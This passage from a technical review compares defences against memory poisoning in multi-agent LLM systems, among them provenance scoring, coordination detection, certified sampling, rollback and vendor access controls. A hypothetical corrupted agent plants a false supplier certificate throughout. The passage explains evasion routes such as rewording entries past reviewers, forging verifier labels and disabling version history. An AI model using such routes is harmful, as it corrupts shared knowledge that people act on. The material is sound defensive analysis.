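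They then let communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 language-model agents build shared knowledge without human help, running each size once with each of three models. The agents worked on customer-support problems for a telecoms company, wrote down what they had learned and reviewed one another's entries. The researchers submitted 12 entries containing injected attacks, and none became community-confirmed. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the 12 were a random sample of possible attacks, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level.

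Entries from the 90-agent communities raised new agents' average score on unseen telecoms tasks from 0.65 to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.79 to 0.89 for Kimi K2.5. GLM-5 already scored 0.96 and barely improved. In a banking test, where agents could look up most of what they needed, shared knowledge made no measurable difference.

Sharing everything without the filter scored 0.88, 0.90 and 1.00 on telecoms with the three models, higher than PerMIT in each case. The filter probably kept out some useful entries along with any bad ones. This comparison involved no attack, so it shows some of the drawbacks of filtering but none of the benefits.

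The main problem for the supplier file is that a value can be trusted in PerMIT and still be false, because trust there records where the value came from and who authorised its use. A reviewer of agent 3's entry would see a plausible sentence about a certificate, with the supplier's email as its source, and would have no reason to refuse it without opening the certifier's register. So q could be close to zero for this entry even if the same reviewer catches every hidden command.

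Jiang and colleagues also didn't test attackers who keep rewording an entry until it gets past live reviewers. If rewording lowered the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 50%, the limit in the table above would rise from 0.9% to 10%.

### Judging an entry by its ancestry

PerMIT asks for confirmation before the agent reads anything untrusted. *MAP-Graph* lets agents read first and checks afterwards whether the entries are trustworthy enough for the action the agents propose. It records each entry's sources and parent entries and calculates a trust value between 0 and 1 from the whole ancestry. For instance, an untrusted or poisoned ancestor multiplies the value by 0.25, and each summary lowers it slightly. The entries behind an answer need a trust value of at least 0.30, those behind an ordinary action 0.60 and those behind a high-risk action 0.85. The system also blocks a high-risk action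 if any supporting entry has an untrusted ancestor.

The evaluation of MAP-Graph used 2,700 synthetic tasks and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the 450 tasks with a poisoned source, no attack succeeded against MAP-Graph, while 31% succeeded against an ordinary shared memory. A version that checked only each entry's own record, without tracing what the entry was derived from, did no better than the ordinary memory, with 36% of attacks succeeding. Tracing is necessary because a summary of a poisoned document can have a clean record of its own.

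The gate was less reliable on 450 tasks about action risk, where it wrongly allowed 9% of the proposed actions. Across all tasks, it chose exactly the right response 73% of the time. The paper highlights a 95% success rate, but that figure counts any safe intervention as a success whenever the right response was not to allow the action.

The tasks came with correct labels for which sources were untrusted, so MAP-Graph would catch agent 3's entry only if someone had labelled the supplier's email. The source-type rule failed in the copying benchmark because of the same weakness. A missing link between an entry and its source is worse than a bad label. Suppose agent 6 summarises agent 3's entry, and the email has a source trust of 0.80 but is labelled "untrusted". MAP-Graph's formula gives the summary a trust value of about 0.17, which is too low even for use in an answer. If nobody recorded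 where the summary came from, the formula assumes a source trust of 0.80 and applies no penalty. The summary then gets 0.68, which is enough for an ordinary action but not for a high-risk order.

### Looking for coordinated entries

An attacker who wants to dominate the search results may plant several entries at once, which leaves a pattern even if the text looks harmless. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) looks for this pattern in the metadata of the entries a query returns. It measures how many come from the same writer, how many were written close together and how many share a session or task label.

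In one example, a query returns four entries, three of which one writer produced within four seconds in a single session. Half of the six possible pairs are therefore close in time, two writers account for all four entries, and three quarters of the entries share a session label. The combined score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so the system flags the results without calling a language model. A model examines each entry only when the metadata are inconclusive.

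Deshmukh and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets. A language model that judged each entry separately detected 38% of the poisoned results on average, while a check of the metadata alone detected 99%. Adding the model to the metadata check left detection at 99%, and the complete system flagged 9.6% of harmless results. Detection fell to 73% when attackers who knew the method changed writers, and to 47% when they avoided all three patterns.

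The method does not cover attacks that use only one bad entry, so agent 3's certificate would pass the metadata check. Honest reports that support each other could also look suspicious. If agents 2, 4 and 7 all check the certifier's register on the same afternoon for the same task, their reports share a time and a task label, and only the fact that different agents wrote them counts in their favour.

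### What a certified limit covers

The guarantee in *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) does apply to a lone bad entry. The system first discards entries without a valid signature, which stops outsiders but not agent 3. To guard against writers with a valid key, it retrieves m entries, draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those five alone. It does this five times. A judge then classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system adopts the most common verdict.

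With m = 20, one bad entry appears in a quarter of the samples. The malicious answer can win a majority only if at least three of the five samples contain the bad entry, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

In 450 trials with one bad entry, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. A-MemGuard's consistency check let through only 3.8% in the same setting, but it offers no guarantee. In a more realistic test, an attacker only talked to the agent, which then wrote and signed the poisoned entry itself. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 5% over 150 trials.

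The limit depends on how many of the retrieved entries are bad, not on how many writers are corrupted. With two bad entries among the 20, the limit rises to 40%, and with three to 68%. Agent 3 could write all three, or it could write one and agents 5 and 6 could repeat its claim in good faith. To keep the limit near 10%, the system has to retrieve about 19 entries for every expected bad one.

Random sampling can also hide true entries. If agent 2's warning is the only entry that records the failed inspection, it too is missing from three quarters of the samples. In Sharma's tests, the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell only from 90% to 85%, but the loss will depend on how many entries record the same fact. The method also needs a judge to recognise malicious answers, and a company that had a reliable one could use it without the vote. Each query takes ten model calls instead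 of one. Sharma leaves signing between agents that write to one another's memory to later work.

### Testing a new entry against the existing memory

Some teams of agents debate a question over several rounds and keep a shared memory of what they have worked out. *EQUIMEM* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, 2026) checks new entries in this memory without asking any agent for an opinion. When one agent proposes an entry, the system picks a random search from each other agent's queue of planned searches and calculates how much the entry would change the results. It also checks whether the entry sits unusually close to many others in the index, which would make it appear in a wide range of searches. The system rejects entries that score badly on either test and gives the rest a weight that affects how easily later searches find them. For memories stored as networks of facts, it applies similar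 tests to the links between facts.

The researchers ran six agents on a small Qwen model and tested them with four benchmarks, three debate systems and four types of memory. With one combination of debate system and memory type, accuracy on a question-answering benchmark was 32% without a safeguard, 42% with A-MemGuard and 56% with EquiMem. One adversarial agent reduced EquiMem's performance by 2% to 5%, and three reduced it by 9% to 16%. Three adversaries reduced the performance of two other safeguards, a language-model judge and a filter for unusual text, by 19% to 35%. EquiMem needs no additional model calls and slows the system by less than 5%.

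The method assumes that the existing memory is a good standard, which is reasonable when most of it is correct. Like SuperLocalMemory's trust scores, it could favour whoever writes first in the supplier file. Agent 2's later correction would change the results of the searches that matter, so it could score worse than agent 3's lie.

### Withdrawing an entry and everything built on it

Agent 3's entry can pass all these checks, and other agents may have used it by the time someone notices. Few systems prepare for this. In their survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues found only 27 that included a way to undo changes, all from 2025 or later. None of the works they examined reported how often recovery from memory corruption succeeded or what resources it required.

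Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since built and tested such a system in *MemTX*. MemTX separates writing an entry from accepting it. A new entry starts as a draft that other agents normally can't see. Before accepting it, the system checks the writer's stated confidence and whether the entry has expired, conflicts with accepted entries, or derives from an entry that has been withdrawn. Agents can't take an irreversible action while a relevant draft is pending.

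None of these checks establishes that a claim is true, and they again favor the first claim about a supplier. Suppose agent 3 falsely records that a supplier is certified, and agent 2, which has the same authority, later records "not certified". The system quarantines agent 2's entry and keeps using the false one until a person reviews the conflict.

What MemTX adds is the ability to undo the damage afterwards. Each entry lists the entries it derives from, so the system can follow these links forward from a bad entry to everything based on it. Suppose an employee learns from the certifier that the supplier has never held a certificate, and withdraws agent 3's entry:

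| Item | Recorded source | What MemTX does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 3's entry: the supplier is certified | The supplier's email | Revokes it |
| Agent 5's entry: the supplier may provide brake parts | Agent 3's entry | Revokes it |
| Agent 6's summary of approved suppliers | Agent 5's entry and entries on other suppliers | Quarantines it until someone rebuilds it from the remaining entries |
| Agent 5's new order, which the company can still cancel | Agent 5's entry | Logs that the order needs cancelling |
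| Agent 5's payment for an earlier delivery | Agent 5's entry | Logs it as an effect that can't be reversed |
| Agent 7's planning note, which names the supplier | None | Nothing |

Agent 7 had read agent 6's summary and copied the supplier's name into its own note, but it didn't record the summary as a source. The system has no link from the summary to the note, so the note stays in the file and looks as reliable as before. If agent 1 reads it the following week, it may order brake parts from the supplier that the company has just removed.

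This gap also showed up in the experiments. The researchers tested nine systems with five models on 90 ordinary cases and 56 harder ones. MemTX completed the most ordinary cases with four of the models and came a close second with the fifth, GPT-5.5. In 24 simulated refund decisions, it was the only system that never paid out based on a wrong entry. But every system, with every model, failed all the cases in one of the harder groups, where an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. With GPT-5.5, the agent copied the text without declaring its source, so MemTX had nothing to check.

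Li and colleagues also used a program to check 5.5 million possible states of the protocol. It found none in which an accepted entry still depended on a revoked one through a recorded link, but it could not detect dependencies that nobody had recorded. The result is useful for checking the software, and the work exposed a bug in an earlier version.

### Recording the links automatically

The operator does not have to rely on agents to name their sources. In MAP-Graph, the software adds the entries an agent has retrieved to the ancestry of whatever the agent writes next. Agent 7's note would then link to agent 6's summary, and the withdrawal would reach it.

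However, automatic links connect a note to too many entries. If agent 7 made four searches and received five entries each time, its note would have up to 20 parents, and withdrawing any one of them would affect the note. It would be sensible to revoke entries whose writers named the withdrawn entry as a source, and to mark those with only an automatic link for review.

MemTX can remove true claims even when links are recorded correctly, because it revokes every claim that derives from a withdrawn one, even if that claim has other good evidence. Suppose agent 4 concluded from both agent 3's notes and its own delivery records that the supplier delivers quickly. Withdrawing the notes would also revoke this conclusion, and agent 4 would have to write it again from the records alone.

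Copies outside the shared store are harder to reach. When a PerMIT community disputes or removes an entry, users who had already confirmed it keep their personal trusted copies. An agent may also have copied the claim into an email or a private file. The operator therefore has to notify everyone who retrieved the entry, which is possible only if the memory logs reads as well as writes.

The claim can also come back after it is revoked. MemTX rejects a new entry that names a revoked one as its source, but agent 3 could reread the supplier's email and write the same sentence with a new link. The employee should therefore add a correction to the file, with the certifier's reply as its source and enough authority to override the claim if it returns.

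The right to withdraw entries also needs protection from abuse. Letting agents withdraw only their own entries isn't enough, because a corrupted agent could contribute accurate reports for months, wait until other agents had built on them, and then withdraw them all. An employee should have to approve the withdrawal of any entry that many others build on.

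## Costs and assumptions in deployed agent systems

A company that rents its agents' memory from a provider starts with the product's default protections. For the supplier file, it matters whether the company can stop agent 3 from changing other agents' entries and can later find out what agent 3 wrote.

### Who may write by default

Anthropic's memory stores let every session write to them by default. If the developer attaches a store as read-only, the file system rejects any write, even if an attacker has persuaded the model to attempt it. Anthropic recommends this setting for every store that an agent doesn't need to change.

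A session can have up to eight stores, so each of the seven purchasing agents can have its own. Agent 5 would get write access to its own store and read-only access to the other six. The company would then have one register for each writer, as Mostéfaoui and colleagues recommend, without writing new storage software. It would still have to export the history regularly, because Anthropic may delete older versions after 30 days.

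In Google's Memory Bank, a language model extracts facts from conversations and merges them with existing memories, though agents can also write entries directly. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* warns about memory poisoning and recommends inspecting prompts and simulating attacks. Google Cloud's *Control access to Memory Bank with IAM Conditions* lists separate roles for reading, writing, and both. An administrator can limit a role to memories with a certain label, such as one user's. These limits don't work for operations that cover many labels, such as listing all memories, so an account that performs those operations must have an unrestricted role.

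The merging step could help a corrupted writer. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, the system deletes an existing memory if it determines that new information invalidates that memory. If agents 2 and 3 shared one collection, agent 3's "certified" could therefore delete agent 2's "not certified". The company could restore the old entry, but only within 48 hours of its deletion. Developers can also switch off the version history, even for a single request. An attacker who controlled agent 3's program, and not just the text it reads, might use this option to change an entry without saving the old version.

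One of Letta's two forms of shared memory, described in Letta's *Shared memory*, consists of blocks of text that every attached agent can edit. A developer can make a block read-only for all agents, but not for just some of them. If two agents rewrite the same block, the later version replaces the earlier one. Letta advises developers to let one agent make the large edits while the others only add text, but a corrupted agent can ignore this rule.

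Letta's newer *Shared memory* page describes shared folders that use Git, the version-control system programmers use for code. Each agent edits its own copy and then sends its changes to the common one. Git identifies each version by a hash that also covers the previous version, much like the signed logs described earlier. However, the author's software fills in the author's name on each change, and nothing verifies that name unless the operator also requires signatures.

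Other products separate agents mainly by labels. Mem0's *Entity-Scoped Memory* describes identifiers for the user, agent, application and session, which a program attaches to each write and query. In LangChain's hosted version of the LangGraph store, all callers share namespaces by default. LangChain tells developers to separate users by adding a login check and code that puts the verified user's identity into the namespace. Writing to an existing key replaces the old value, according to course notes from Brain Drip.

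Labeling memory entries so that a program can find the right ones doesn't necessarily stop other programs from reading them. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing* says that selecting one session's records in the company's own product is "not a promise that other authorized callers cannot query those records".

| Product | Who may write by default | Read-only access | Old versions |
|---|---|---|---|
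| Anthropic memory stores | Every session with the store attached | For each session | At least 30 days, with the session that made each change |
| Google Memory Bank | Accounts with a writing role | A separate role | 365 days by default, but developers can switch them off |
| Letta blocks | Every attached agent | For the whole block only | None described |
| Letta Git folders | Every attached agent | None described | Git history |
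| LangGraph store | Every caller | Through the developer's own code | A new value replaces the old one |

None of the guides from Anthropic, Google and Letta describes a way for agents to sign entries. A company that wants signatures has to add them itself, for instance by having the software around each agent sign the text before it reaches the store. Otherwise, the company has to rely on the provider's records to identify who wrote each entry.

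### Labels for trust in a common format

Google's Open Knowledge Format, published in June 2026, stores knowledge as text files with a block of labels at the top, so that agents from different makers can read them. *Google adds trust & provenance to Open Knowledge Format* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the optional labels that version 0.2 added in July. They can record a claim's sources, who wrote it, who verified it, and when someone should check it again. Google decided against a built-in credibility score, so each reader has to apply its own rules.

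A reader can sort files into three tiers: unverified, confirmed by a machine, and reviewed by a human. *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* (2026) explains that one human name in the list of verifiers is enough for the top tier, and that the tiers don't control access. Because the labels are ordinary text in the file, agent 3 can add an employee's name as a verifier if it can edit the file, and nothing in the format will expose the forgery. To prevent this, the company would have to let only its review software write that label, or add signatures with a separate tool.

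The format allows a stronger check on calculated figures. The company can store an approved calculation, such as a supplier's average delivery time, and let agents fill in only the supplier and the dates. Ordinary code then compares the record of the run with the approved version and rejects the result if the calculations differ. This prevents Agent 3 from inventing an average, but a false delivery date in the underlying records would still distort the result.

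### Testing a service in production

A running service may not enforce the rules in its documentation. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports the developers' own tests of one such service, MemClaw. Each customer's agents are grouped into fleets. An agent at trust level 1 should be able to read only its own fleet's entries, while an agent at level 2 should also be able to read other fleets' entries.

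On 30 May 2026, a level-1 agent requested another fleet's entry by its ID number and received it. The service had identified the agent, but the code handling such requests checked only whether the agent belonged to the right customer. The developers fixed this the next day. In a retest, level-1 agents failed in all 36 attempts to read other fleets' entries, while level-2 agents succeeded in all 36.

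A gap like this affects only reading, but it would still matter to the supplier file because the company needs working read restrictions to keep observers' reports separate.

Search also returned entries that an agent should not have seen. This happened in 72 of the 164 searches in which the researchers asked for results suited to a particular agent, using a key with access to all of the customer's data. But in another test, agents from other fleets found none of the protected entries in 80 searches, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

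MemClaw also failed to check many contradictory entries. When two entries conflict, the service should mark the older one as outdated. The researchers submitted 200 pairs of conflicting statements, such as two different locations for the same computer service. A filter for near-duplicates rejected 206 of the 400 entries before the contradiction check ran. In the 90 pairs where both entries got through, the check marked the older one as outdated every time. The test may exaggerate the problem, because many of the generated statements had identical wording.

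The same filter could do a lot of harm in the supplier file. "The supplier is certified" and "the supplier is not certified" are nearly the same text, so once agent 3's entry is in the file, the filter might reject agent 2's correction as a duplicate. If agent 2 wrote first, the filter might reject agent 4's matching report for the same reason, leaving only one report to count. When both conflicting entries get in, the newer one takes precedence, so agent 3 can override agent 2's entry by writing last.

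The paper proposes checking for contradictions before duplicates, which would let agent 2's correction into the memory. But a memory that counts confirmations also has to keep reports that agree, and it can't automatically favor the latest claim.

MemClaw did better at keeping track of sources. The researchers wrote 50 chains of four entries, in which each entry after the first was derived from the one before. They could trace every chain back to its start and identify the correct writers. The test program supplied the links, so this shows that MemClaw preserves the links it receives, but not that real agents would declare their sources.

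The service's developers ran these tests themselves, using one customer account and no attackers trying to evade the rules. The access gap is still informative because the developers found it in their own product only when they tested with individual agents' keys.

### What it takes to check 1,000 facts

Suppose the seven agents record 1,000 facts about suppliers, and the company compares four policies: no check, one reviewer, three observers on the same model, and three observers on different models. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so let p be the price of a million input tokens. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

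- The agent that records a fact has already looked it up for its own work, so it counts as one of the three observers at no extra cost.
- A reviewer makes one model call. It reads 2,000 tokens of instructions and 2,000 tokens from the source that the writer cites.
- An observer finds the evidence itself in four calls. It starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and each later call adds 2,000 tokens of search results or documents. Since every call includes the material from the earlier ones, the observer reads 2,000 + 4,000 + 6,000 + 8,000 = 20,000 tokens.
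- Each call produces 200 tokens of output, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token.
- A call takes five seconds, and the observers work at the same time.
- In the version with different models, one extra observer's model costs twice as much and takes ten seconds per call, while the other's costs half as much.

| Check | Extra model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Cost if p = $2 | Delay per fact |
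|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 1,000 | 4 million | 0.2 million | 5p | $10 | 5 seconds |
| Three observers, same model | 8,000 | 40 million | 1.6 million | 48p | $96 | 20 seconds |
| Three observers, different models | 8,000 | 40 million | 1.6 million | 60p | $120 | 40 seconds |

The $2 price is only an example. Observation costs almost ten times as much as review because each observer has to search for evidence and reread what it finds. With the same model throughout, the 2,000 extra observations would keep each of the seven agents busy for about 95 minutes.

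Billing rules and model settings could change these figures. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for input it had just processed, the cost of three observers on the same model would fall from 48p to about 26p. If the models reasoned at length and produced 2,000 tokens per call, the cost would rise to 120p.

Employees' time may cost more than the models. In the PerMIT tests, the reviewing models rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless text. At those rates, 80 to 320 true facts out of 1,000 would go to an employee. At three minutes each, that is 4 to 16 hours of work, or $160 to $640 at $40 an hour. With employees' time included, one reviewer could cost more than three observers. When three observers all answer a yes/no question, at least two of their reports always match, so fewer of their cases need an employee.

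Observers cost more than a reviewer, but they may find new evidence, such as the certifier's register, while the reviewer reads only the source the writer cites.

In Kohli's tests, models from different companies shared errors almost as often as models from the same company, so paying another 12p for different models may add little. An ordinary program that looks up the supplier's number in the register would probably be better value, because it uses no tokens once a programmer has written it.

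The company can check some facts more carefully than others. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 facts are safety certificates. Using three observers on the same model for the certificates and one reviewer for the other 950 facts would cost about 7p, or $14 at the example price. Certificates expire, so the company should also repeat the check. Checking the 50 certificates every month for a year would cost about 29p.

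### Why more copies cost less than more observations

Storing several copies of the facts takes far fewer resources. Suppose an entry with its signature and search index takes up 8 kilobytes. One copy of the 1,000 facts then needs 8 megabytes, and the four replicas that protect signed entries against one corrupted server need 32 megabytes. With three reports on every fact, four replicas would still need less than 100 megabytes. The operator can add a replica without having a language model read anything again.

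The main expense is running and maintaining four servers, especially if they use different software so that one flaw can't affect them all. This expense barely depends on the number of facts. If the agents record 10,000 facts instead of 1,000, the same servers can hold them, but observation costs ten times as much.

Storage delays are also usually shorter than the delays from model calls. In the contradiction test, half of MemClaw's writes took less than about 1.8 seconds, although the slowest 1% took more than 19. New entries were searchable as soon as the write finished. A quorum also has to wait for answers from several servers, but Gnan and colleagues measured average delays of less than half a second for replicas on different continents, which is much less time than an observer needs to make four model calls.

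A small budget could therefore pay for good storage integrity while leaving the truth of the entries almost unprotected.

### One company, several organisations or an open community

The company in the example controls all seven agents. The same file would need different protection if several manufacturers shared it, or if anyone could contribute.

| | One operator's fleet | Several organisations | Open community |
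|---|---|---|---|
| **Known identities** | Yes, the operator issues them | Yes for organisations, each of which identifies its own agents | No, unless members prove who they are |
| **Limit on corrupted writers** | Reasonable if the operator stops errors from spreading | Reasonable for the number of dishonest organisations | None while new identities are cheap |
| **Independent errors** | Unlikely if the agents share a model | Partly, since sources may differ even if models don't | Unknown |
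| **Trusted store** | Yes, if the operator trusts its provider | Not if one member runs it alone | Depends on the host |
| **Feedback** | Fast for prices and deliveries, slow for safety | Limited to results that members share | Mostly what each reader finds out itself |
| **Protections that apply** | Write restrictions, one log per agent, separate observations, reputation for routine facts, withdrawal of bad entries | Signatures, replicas run by different members, one vote per organisation | Signatures, direct verification, trust scores based on each reader's own results |

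Write restrictions are easy to introduce in the company's own fleet because one administrator controls every agent. But someone who takes over the administrator's account can corrupt all seven agents at once, and a faulty model update could do the same. The company therefore shouldn't choose f on the assumption that agents fail independently.

Suppose four manufacturers share the file, and at most one is dishonest. If each runs one replica, the four replicas can preserve signed entries without a trusted operator. To decide whether a claim is true, each manufacturer gets one vote, however many agents it has. Three must have checked the claim separately, and two must agree. This may take less extra work than it sounds if several manufacturers buy from the same supplier and would have checked the claim anyway. If only one deals with a supplier, the others have to investigate just for this purpose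 or leave the claim unconfirmed.

A member may also have a reason to lie, for instance to drive competitors away from a supplier with little spare capacity. Signatures would at least show which manufacturer made the claim. Lemma, which makes an add-on for the Open Knowledge Format, argues that an organisation using another's knowledge for audits or payments needs machine-readable proof of who issued it and proof that nobody has changed it.

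Shared access also needs more detailed records. *Collaborative Memory* describes a design that permanently records which agents contributed to each piece of shared memory, which resources they used and when. The system can check these records against a reader's current permissions, so a manufacturer that leaves the group loses access to material based on the other members' private documents.

The members may also want to check what software each other's servers run. TRACE, a specification hosted by the Linux Foundation, uses evidence from the computer's hardware for this kind of check. Such evidence could show that a member's replica runs the agreed program, but the program could still store a false report.

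In an open community, most counting rules stop working unless creating new identities is hard enough to limit f, the number of corrupted writers. Signatures, add-only files and certificates signed by the certifier remain useful because they don't depend on f.

For everything else, agent 5 can only treat the file as a list of things to test. That is enough for choosing a packaging supplier, but agent 5 must get confirmation directly from the certifier before it buys brake parts.
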